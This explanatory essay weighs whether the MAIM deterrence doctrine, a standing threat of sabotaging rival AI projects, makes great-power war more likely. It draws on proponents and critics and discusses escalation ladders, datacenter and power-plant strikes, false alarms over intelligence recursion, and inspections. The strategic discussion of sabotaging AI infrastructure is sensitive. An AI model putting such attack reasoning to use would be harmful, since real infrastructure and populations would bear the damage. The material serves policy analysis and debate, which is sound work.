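# Does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) Make Preventive War More Likely?

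## What MAIM proposes and what counts as preventive war

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to keep one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics, several of them at the American policy research organization RAND, argue that the doctrine makes attacks on a rival's AI projects acceptable and so makes war between great powers more likely.

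Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gave MAIM its name in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and building up domestic chip manufacturing, but Michael Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, calls MAIM the linchpin in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He had earlier helped write RAND's first reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which came out within days of the original paper.

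### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state builds superintelligence, its rivals should be afraid whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can stop it from achieving its aims. They compare this lead to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If the state loses control, the system endangers every country, including the one that built it.

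Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND reply, describes what enthusiasts expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks. His chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), lists four advantages: military and cyber power that other states could not defend against, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Mueller reports these hopes without endorsing them. If AI systems took over AI research with full autonomy, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, a small lead could also grow quickly before anyone else caught up.

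The next premise, held by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney agrees that computing power is an easy target because it is currently very centralized. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These judgments concern different tasks, since delaying one project is much easier than wrecking a country's whole AI industry.

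If rivals have both the motive and the means, the argument goes, they will act, and a state that expects them to act has little reason to race. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat alone could be enough to deter it. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay from the same week as the paper, Hendrycks and Schmidt write that if China pulled ahead of the American laboratories and came close to building AI that improves itself, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. If the United States were ahead instead, they would expect the same threat from Xi Jinping, or from Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first.

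The risk of war depends on how the United States responds to sabotage, a step this account covers only briefly. Delaney restates the argument as three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is in the lead: (1) China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence; (2) China will therefore attack American AI projects; and (3) the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Sabotage leads to restraint only if the third claim holds. If the United States retaliates instead, the first two claims lead towards the war that the critics fear.

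### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building and how far along it is. The next is covert sabotage, which is meant to slow the project without revealing who did it, or even that sabotage occurred. Overt cyberattacks, which do visible damage, come third, followed by physical strikes on datacenters or the power plants that supply them. The highest rung is broader hostilities, in which a state may threaten things unrelated to AI.

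"Superintelligence Strategy" calls strikes on datacenters "likely unnecessary", evidently on the assumption that less severe sabotage would usually be enough. Delaney's list of possible acts includes missile strikes and even nuclear detonations, though he thinks likelihood falls steeply with severity.

Attacks higher on the escalation ladder are more destructive and outrageous, and the victim can more easily tell who carried them out. Mueller singles out both differences in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A government that finds a fault in a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, may never learn that somebody caused it, but if a missile destroys a datacenter, the government will probably know whom to blame and its public will expect a response. People who disagree about whether "an attack" would start a war may have different kinds of attack in mind.

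### Preventive war, preventive attack and preemptive attack

Scholars of war have long distinguished preemptive attacks from preventive ones. RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) describes a preemptive attack as one that a state launches because it expects an imminent enemy attack and would rather strike first. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it.

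Their standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, and they think it may be the only clear case of a preemptive war in a century. Preventive wars and attacks are more common. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too strong to defeat, which helped push them into the First World War. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, in each case to deal with a danger that was not imminent.

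The Pentagon's definitions, quoted in the RAND study, are stricter. They require "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent" for a preemptive attack, and they define a preventive war as one begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable but not imminent. The study argues that requiring certainty is too narrow for most analysis, because a state can preempt an attack that it thinks is only likely.

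Mueller's 2025 chapter gives "preventive attack" a deliberately loose definition. The term covers any action a state takes to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, using armed force or related means such as cyberattacks rather than the tools of normal peaceful competition. Mueller reserves "preventive war" for the narrower case in which a state goes to war because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later.

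On these definitions, every maiming attack is a preventive attack, and MAIM consists of threats to make such attacks. A preventive attack does not always start a war, however. A covert operation that ruins a training run would lead to war only if the victim retaliated and the fighting spread. A missile strike on a great power's datacenters would arguably be an act of war from the outset. The objection that MAIM leads to preventive war therefore depends on which attacks states would choose and how their victims would respond.

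Writers on MAIM seldom use "preventive" and "preemptive" consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in the paper, while Hendrycks and Schmidt call the same thing "preemptive sabotage" in their Time essay. Delaney calls maiming attacks "pre-emptive". Mazarr warns of both preventive war and preemptive strikes in a single essay. This inconsistency goes back at least to 2002, when the Bush administration's National Security Strategy applied "preemption" to strikes on threats that were not yet imminent. The RAND researchers complain that this usage badly confused the terms.

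International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense, but usually not a preventive one. Training an AI model does not in itself mean that a state is about to attack anyone. Nearly all maiming attacks would therefore be preventive, and calling them "preemptive" makes them sound more legitimate than they are.

Some cases fall between preemption and preventive war. The RAND study notes that a distant threat sometimes calls for immediate action because the chance to stop it is about to disappear, as Israel judged when it bombed Osirak. A government that believed its rival was days away from an intelligence recursion would be in a similar position. It would feel the time pressure of preemption even though no enemy attack was on the way.

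### Precedents from the early nuclear age

Hendrycks and colleagues support their forecast with two cases in which people considered preventive action against an emerging nuclear rival. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could become a nuclear power. In the early 1960s American officials considered plans to cripple China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. *Striking First* includes American deliberations about both countries among its case studies, listing the Soviet case under preventive war and the Chinese case under preventive attack.

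The episodes fit MAIM well in that the danger in each was a capability the rival did not yet have, and the proposed remedy was to act before the rival acquired it. They are weaker evidence of what states will do. The United States attacked neither country, and it coexisted with both after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China tested its own in 1964. The precedents show that serious people will contemplate prevention when they fear a shift in power, but they don't show that governments will carry it out.

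### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Washington came to rely on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition from which MAIM takes its name. MAD depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. If both sides can hide or protect enough nuclear weapons from a surprise attack, neither can win by striking first. A leader who receives an alarming report can wait before acting, because enough of the country's weapons would survive an attack.

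Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel between the outcomes of MAD and MAIM. Under MAD, no power dares to launch a nuclear attack because it expects a crippling response, and the same expectation would deter any power from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence under MAIM. Mazarr answers that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM is enforced by a first strike.

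MAIM differs most clearly from MAD when the threat fails to deter. Under MAD, a state retaliates after suffering a nuclear attack. If a rival ignores a MAIM threat, the state that made it must itself commit the first hostile act, against a rival that has attacked nobody and may not yet have the AI that everyone fears. MAIM also works only while AI projects remain easy to disrupt, whereas MAD is more stable when weapons are hard to destroy. This is one reason the MAIM proposal includes measures such as transparency and building datacenters far from cities.

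The argument for MAIM has to be that a state can't wait to retaliate until a rival misuses its superintelligence, because a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could block or survive any retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes this. He argues that AGI will give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear adversary or a perfect defense against its missiles, since that adversary can use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, such a state could still retaliate after a rival builds AGI, and would have much less urgent reason to attack early. That may not be enough to prevent war, because, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent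 has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

### Forecast and recommendation

Delaney's review separates two claims that Hendrycks and colleagues make for MAIM. The first, which he calls descriptive MAIM, is the forecast that no state will develop superintelligence on its own, because its rivals will threaten or carry out attacks that stop it. The second, normative MAIM, is the view that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who care about the outcome should help bring this about.

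Hendrycks and Schmidt present MAIM both as a description of where the great powers are heading and as a policy for governments to adopt. They hold that the great powers are already approaching a MAIM-like condition, and in their Time essay they expect it to become the default. The same essay urges the United States to make clear that a destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, expand its capacity for cyberattacks, and watch its adversaries' AI programs more closely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the paper as "a call to action" that policymakers must put into effect. That statement covers the whole strategy, including nonproliferation and chip factories, so the Time essay is better evidence that Hendrycks and Schmidt want governments to threaten retaliation.

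The objection has limited force against the forecast alone. If rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence regardless of what anyone wrote about it, the danger of war comes from the race, and MAIM is only a name for the sabotage that follows. A critic could answer that the forecast is probably wrong, as Delaney's own estimate of about one in four implies, or that publishing it helps to make it true, if governments begin preparing for attacks they would not otherwise have considered.

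The recommendation is more open to criticism, because a government that adopts the threat is responsible for the risks it creates. Whether adopting it raises the risk of war depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war with a negotiated joint slowdown, and with a world in which China never attacks and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would probably end with an AI that nobody controls might accept some added risk of war to prevent that outcome. Mazarr compares MAIM with a different alternative, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and each makes its own society harder to disrupt. If governments could make that arrangement last, a standing threat of sabotage would be much harder to justify.

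## The critics' case: a standing threat of sabotage makes war more likely

Most critics of MAIM accept that a rival close to superintelligence would alarm any government, but they object to turning that alarm into a standing threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues set out most of this case in RAND's reply of March 13, 2025, and Mazarr developed it in 2026. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, defended MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that the race itself creates the danger and that MAIM gives states a more orderly way to handle it.

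### First strikes as standing policy

Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence, based on his reading of the Cold War. He writes that both superpowers explored weapons and doctrines for striking first, but their senior leaders always recognized that a large nuclear strike would be futile. Under MAIM, he argues, governments would face a constant danger of preemption.

Wildeford and Delaney make the comparison in more detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay for policy researcher Peter Wildeford's newsletter. They list seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation nearly certain, including a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, an obvious culprit and weapons that survive a first strike. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these conditions and that the other three are in doubt.

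Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that a state that sabotages a rival's project is not retaliating, so it doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike. No one needs to know who carried out the sabotage either, because the prospect of sabotage can deter by itself. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also point out that MAD has worked even when its own assumptions were under strain, and that MAIM has the more modest goal of delaying destabilizing projects for some years until states can move to a verifiable system.

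This answers much of Wildeford and Delaney's list. It doesn't answer Mazarr's objection, since Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works by acting first. It also doesn't address the risk that the victim retaliates. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Iranian case tells us little about how safely two nuclear powers could sabotage each other, because Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation against the United States.

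### Unclear thresholds and false alarms

A state that launches a maiming attack too early may hit an ordinary software business, and if it waits too long, its rival's AI may be able to defeat the attack. Rehman and colleagues argued that governments would find it very hard to tell when the right moment had arrived. In a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they wrote that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

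Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to monitor each other's AI progress. Spies and satellites can count chips and datacenters, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Development is also spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. More aggressive spying might not help, because spies who check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

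Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design. Since a government that misses a real bid for superintelligence could lose everything, it will lean towards attacking when in doubt. Its rival knows this and may attack first. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral.

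David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that an intelligence recursion can serve as a red line for deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a usable red line must be one that everyone can understand, that others can monitor, and that a state can't avoid crossing if it does the forbidden thing. Through a tactic known as salami slicing, a laboratory could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend a model's abilities after training. Once AI systems are capable of a recursion, it may also proceed too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.

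Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recursion as a red line. They say disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They take Abecassis to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks, and reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the recursion starts, which leaves plenty of time to act. If the recursion turns out to be too late a red line, they add, inspections and other transparency measures could support earlier ones.

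Their answer on timing is in some tension with their reason for fearing a recursion. Elsewhere in the essay they warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting AI research at machine speed. MAIM depends on a recursion being fast enough that rivals can't catch up by ordinary means, but slow enough that they can detect, confirm and disrupt it. A recursion lasting a year might meet both requirements, but one lasting two weeks would not. Experts have not settled which to expect. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise" and records disagreement about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

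Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has since published figures that can be used to test the red line. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

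Humans still supervised the work, so this was not a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But it is hard to say at what point in such a rise a rival would decide that a line had been crossed. A datacenter looks much the same from outside whether people or AI systems decide which experiment to run next, and nothing obvious changes when the share reaches 40% or 80%. Between February and August the share doubled about every six weeks, or faster, and two more doublings would take it to roughly 100%. That pace probably can't last, because the tasks that people still lead are likely to be the hardest to hand over, but a foreign government deciding whether to attack couldn't be sure of that.

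Even evaluators with access to a company's private data have trouble interpreting the evidence. METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks, reviewed non-public data from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the key evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. A rival government seeking reassurance would ask for much the same information, and Anthropic would have the same reason to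 refuse.

These findings don't rule out the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because an early warning threshold is meant to lie well short of a full recursion, and thousands of AIs working with no human direction might be easier to identify than the gradual approach to that point. But the findings do support Abecassis's complaint that a state waiting for an unmistakable recursion leaves itself almost no margin for error. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Other states could monitor that line far more easily, but a great deal of useful AI development would cross it.

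False alarms could do a lot of damage because they could outnumber correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a rival is making a real bid for superintelligence. Suppose intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 20% of the time when there was none. In 1,000 such situations, the agencies would catch 90 of the 100 real bids and raise 180 false alarms in the other 900 cases. Only 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, would be correct.

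A government might attack anyway. With these numbers, attacking on an alarm makes sense if failing to stop a real bid would be more than twice as bad as attacking by mistake, and a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could easily believe that. For nine in ten alarms to be real, its agencies would have to cut their false alarm rate from 20% to about 1%. If another source with the same error rates independently raised the alarm too, the chance of a real bid would rise from 33% to about 69%. The second alarm would add nothing if both sources had fallen for the same disinformation. The length of a recursion matters most here, because a government could wait for the second source if it had months but not if it had only days.

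Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence doesn't require precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but expect regular talks between governments to make a rough line clearer over time.

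Ambiguity of this kind can deter. But if the power grid were attacked, the United States would know that its own grid had failed, and the only open question would be whether the damage was bad enough for a nuclear response. Under MAIM, a government would also be unsure of the basic facts, which lie inside another country's laboratories. The example also raises a problem for MAIM, because some of the cyberattacks a rival might use against American AI projects, such as attacks on the power plants that feed datacenters, are ones this nuclear threat is meant to prevent.

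Better transparency would ease most of these problems, and MAIM's supporters want more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of a maiming attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, yet it is supposed to gain the ability to detect them by making the threat. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be a more dangerous kind of coercion. The critics' argument about mistaken attacks therefore holds until inspections are in place. Hendrycks and Khoja show how states might reduce the danger later, but they largely don't address the period before then.

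### Threats that states would have to carry out

Deterrence keeps the peace only if the threat is enough to make a state hold back, and Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would be. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI development incurs "essentially the same costs" as one whose rival sabotages its program, because both lose the program. A state that expects to lose its program either way may as well keep going and hope to succeed.

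In a simple model, let W be the value of reaching superintelligence first, c the cost of the attempt, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and D any further damage from the attack. If not racing is worth zero, a state that considers only the expected value will race whenever (1 − p)W is greater than c + pD. If the saboteur hits only the AI project, D is close to zero. Even with a 90% chance of failure, racing is then worthwhile if W is more than ten times c. People who believe that superintelligence brings world domination would put W far higher than that.

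Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers track a training run closely and can return to a version saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, while both programs kept advancing more slowly. Abecassis has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he warns that the sample is small.

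To deter a determined rival, the saboteur would therefore have to raise D by threatening things the rival values besides its AI project. Theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which works by making the attempt likely to fail. Punishment usually carries a greater risk of escalation. Mazarr sees a further incentive to race, because a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack arrives could block it.

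Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the rival kept racing. Other states would respond in steps, each showing more concern and willingness to go further. If they tied their threats to the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its datacenters would also divert money and effort from research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, this would confirm its "belligerent intentions" to the other states, which could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They doubt that a state expecting all this would race regardless of the consequences.

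Part of this is persuasive. Rehman and colleagues assume that a state which gives in to the threat loses its whole program. But if the threat covers only a recursion, the state can keep building and selling AI under human direction, so it loses much less by giving in than by being sabotaged. As Abecassis grants, leaders may also be more cautious than in the simple model and refuse a gamble that is likely to waste an enormous investment.

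However, the bargain works only if restraint keeps a state safe, and false alarms make restraint less safe. On the illustrative figures above, a rival that attacked on every alarm would hit a racing state 90% of the time and a restrained state 20% of the time. A government that might be sabotaged even if it shows restraint has good reason to protect its datacenters, as does any government worried about ordinary hackers and thieves. Mazarr recommends such protection as a way to keep the peace. If other states take it as proof of aggressive intent, they will mistake some defensive governments for aggressors and escalate against them.

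Hendrycks and Khoja give good reasons to think that graduated pressure could slow a race, but those reasons don't show that it would avoid war. The pressure they describe consists of real attacks, which grow more severe if the rival keeps going.

### Whether sabotage would become legitimate

Rehman and colleagues also object to the threat in principle, calling it "unilateral and coercive". This objection implies a higher risk of war only with two more steps. First, governments hold back from attacking each other's industries partly because such attacks are widely thought to be wrong, and a doctrine that names some AI projects as fair targets would weaken that restraint. Second, weaker restraint would lead to more attacks, some of them based on poor evidence, and any of them could provoke retaliation.

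Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to come to see a very large training run or datacenter as an act of war. They point out that people now regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on datacenters as unacceptable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that RAND "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence as the coercive party, and a rival that threatens to sabotage it as trying to preserve some balance of power. They write that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and they expect norms to shift here too as security officials come to understand superintelligence and grow more wary of attempts to build it and more accepting of efforts to disrupt them.

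The appeal to self-defense works only if the rival is bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, on what AI-led research could achieve. If planning one is enough to justify self-defense, China could already claim a right to sabotage the leading American laboratories. If the recursion must already be under way, a state claiming self-defense would need the kind of intelligence that Arnold and Abecassis think governments will struggle to get.

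MAIM's proponents and critics both expect it to make sabotage more acceptable, but they disagree about whether to welcome that. The effect on the risk of war depends largely on who accepts the new norm. If Washington and Beijing both came to regard an intelligence recursion as intolerable, fewer laboratories would attempt one, and a government whose laboratory did so might treat the sabotage that followed as a penalty it had been warned about. If each government accepted sabotage only when its own side carried it out, governments would order attacks more readily but would be no more willing to forgive them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that officials will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's project, but they give much less reason to think that the rival's public would agree.

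An international agreement could narrow that gap. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, with member countries willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. His proposal allows for more violence than most maiming attacks would involve, but many governments would have agreed in advance on what to forbid. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement, while the minimal forms need no new treaty. RAND's charge of unilateral coercion applies most strongly to the minimal forms, which a government could also adopt soonest.

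## The authors' case: the race creates the danger and MAIM contains it

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could start a war, but they don't think MAIM would be the cause. They argue that governments would be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine. Among rational states, they write, "if cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable". They think governments must choose between improvising sabotage in a panic and conducting it under rules both sides understand.

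### What would happen without MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Russia could try to steal the best American models or disrupt the projects that produce them. If it lost hope of doing either, they write, it might prefer outright preventive war. For a desperate state, sabotage could therefore be a substitute for war as well as the step towards war that critics describe.

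Game theory gives this claim some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In such a game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In Root's version, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, yet both countries choose sabotage. The payoffs alone produce this result, without any doctrine. But a prisoner's dilemma assumes that sabotage benefits the country that carries it out, which is much of what MAIM's critics dispute. A single round also leaves out retaliation and all later dealings.

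Cooperation can survive if rival states expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual sabotage is worth 1 to each, and sabotaging a restrained rival is worth 5 to the attacker. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, neither side gains by sabotaging first as long as each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. A state that expects its rival to win outright doesn't expect many more rounds, so the temptation to attack should be strongest when superintelligence looks close.

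The risk of war is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that an attack leads to war. Suppose that each is 20% without MAIM, so the risk of war is 4%. Suppose also that MAIM makes attacks more acceptable, which raises the chance of one to 30%, but that its rules halve the chance that an attack leads to war, to 10%. The risk of war then falls to 3%. But if the chance of an attack without MAIM were only 5%, MAIM would raise the risk of war from 1% to 3%.

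These numbers are invented, but they show how much the defense of MAIM depends on governments being likely to attack even without it. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives one reason to doubt that they are. China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and make better use of it. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories and gain little from disabling them.

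### How the stabilizing measures would lower the risk

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on an escalation ladder so that neither misreads the other. If both governments know that covert sabotage is a low rung, a state whose training run is ruined can take the sabotage as a warning about its AI project rather than the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line if talks have failed to make this clear. This works only if the victim doesn't mistake the sabotage for a software bug.

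Hendrycks explains why he prefers cyberattacks to missiles in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal and national security publication Lawfare. He calls a missile strike extremely escalatory and unnecessary, because an attacker could instead disable the power plant that supplies a datacenter. A cyberattack is less likely to kill people, and the victim can more easily play it down.

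Attacking a power plant is much more provocative if the plant also supplies a city. This is one reason Hendrycks wants datacenters in remote places. He borrows the idea of "city avoidance" from nuclear strategy, in which the superpowers came to aim at each other's military bases instead of cities. If an attack harmed fewer civilians, the government would face less pressure to retaliate, but this would also make attacking less risky. Mueller notes that a state trying to deter attacks might do the opposite and place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate.

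Inspections would help governments distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary software business. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed surveillance aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a datacenter and report only whether its owner was following the rules, without revealing the owner's secrets.

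They mention joint off-switches more briefly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes a related device, a chip that others could deactivate remotely after a confirmed violation. A government could then stop a dangerous training run without destroying anything, and both sides would know who had stopped it and why. But each would give its rival a way to cripple its AI industry during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. Requiring both governments to agree to each shutdown would prevent this, but it would also let a violator block the shutdown of its own chips.

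Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. This restraint would also keep milder forms of sabotage available, making a worried government less likely to launch missiles.

### From threats to agreements

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will break any AI treaty not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a wary government won't accept a halt in development unless it can detect cheating and stop it. States can already do both, if crudely, through espionage and sabotage, without anyone's permission. Once each side can spoil the other's project, each has a reason to show that its own datacenters are harmless. Inspections would let them show this, and would later make it possible to enforce narrower limits.

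Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct this argument before criticizing it. In their reconstruction, the two countries reach a settlement that limits AI development in both, because each prefers it to war. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks says states might accept superintelligence if the project were multilateral or clearly shared its benefits, but only much later.

The history of arms control partly supports the case for MAIM. Brundage notes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. A promise to limit AI would likewise be worth little if nobody could check that it was being kept.

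It is less clear that threats would lead to inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would need intrusive access, which could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. MAIM makes this problem worse because the inspectors' government would also have plans to disable the datacenters they inspect, and checking that a datacenter is harmless might teach them a good deal about how to disable it. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state more reason both to prove its innocence and to keep inspectors out. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose might solve this, but both governments would have to trust them first.

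### Does the danger of the race justify the threat?

The claim that states would attack rival AI projects anyway supports MAIM more as a forecast than as a recommendation. A government deciding whether to threaten such attacks has to compare MAIM with the best alternative policy, not just with an unmanaged race.

Some of Hendrycks's remarks also make it harder to treat the attacks as inevitable. In the March 2025 podcast by Frazier and colleagues, he said he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar. He also wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when officials began to take AI more seriously. If his paper can influence what they do then, it can make sabotage more likely as well as more orderly.

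Only two of the stabilizing measures, building up cyberweapons and leaving datacenters exposed, depend on the threat of sabotage. Governments could adopt the others without it. A country can build datacenters in the desert for its own reasons, and two governments can discuss how they would respond to a serious cyberattack without endorsing sabotage. Inspections could rest on other incentives. Brundage would make access to advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing depend on meeting verified standards, with tariffs or embargoes for states that refuse. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for keeping military AI distinct from civilian AI. Companies would join partly to avoid losing access to lucrative markets.

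Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't rush to accept verification without a strong reason. Access to chips may not give both sides one, because American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most advanced AI chips. Washington can therefore withhold chips from Beijing more easily than the reverse, and China might see sabotage as its best leverage over the American laboratories. So governments could take the less demanding measures without MAIM, but they might not get inspections, which would do the most to prevent mistaken attacks.

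### Enforcing agreed standards

In extreme cases, such as an AI system that helps spread weapons of mass destruction, Brundage would have a coalition of law-abiding states threaten military action. He admits that there may seem to be "a fine line" between this and a preemptive strike, but considers the distinction critical. States that enforce an agreed standard can point to a well-defined rule that the target has broken, whereas preemptive strikes happen partly because no such rule exists.

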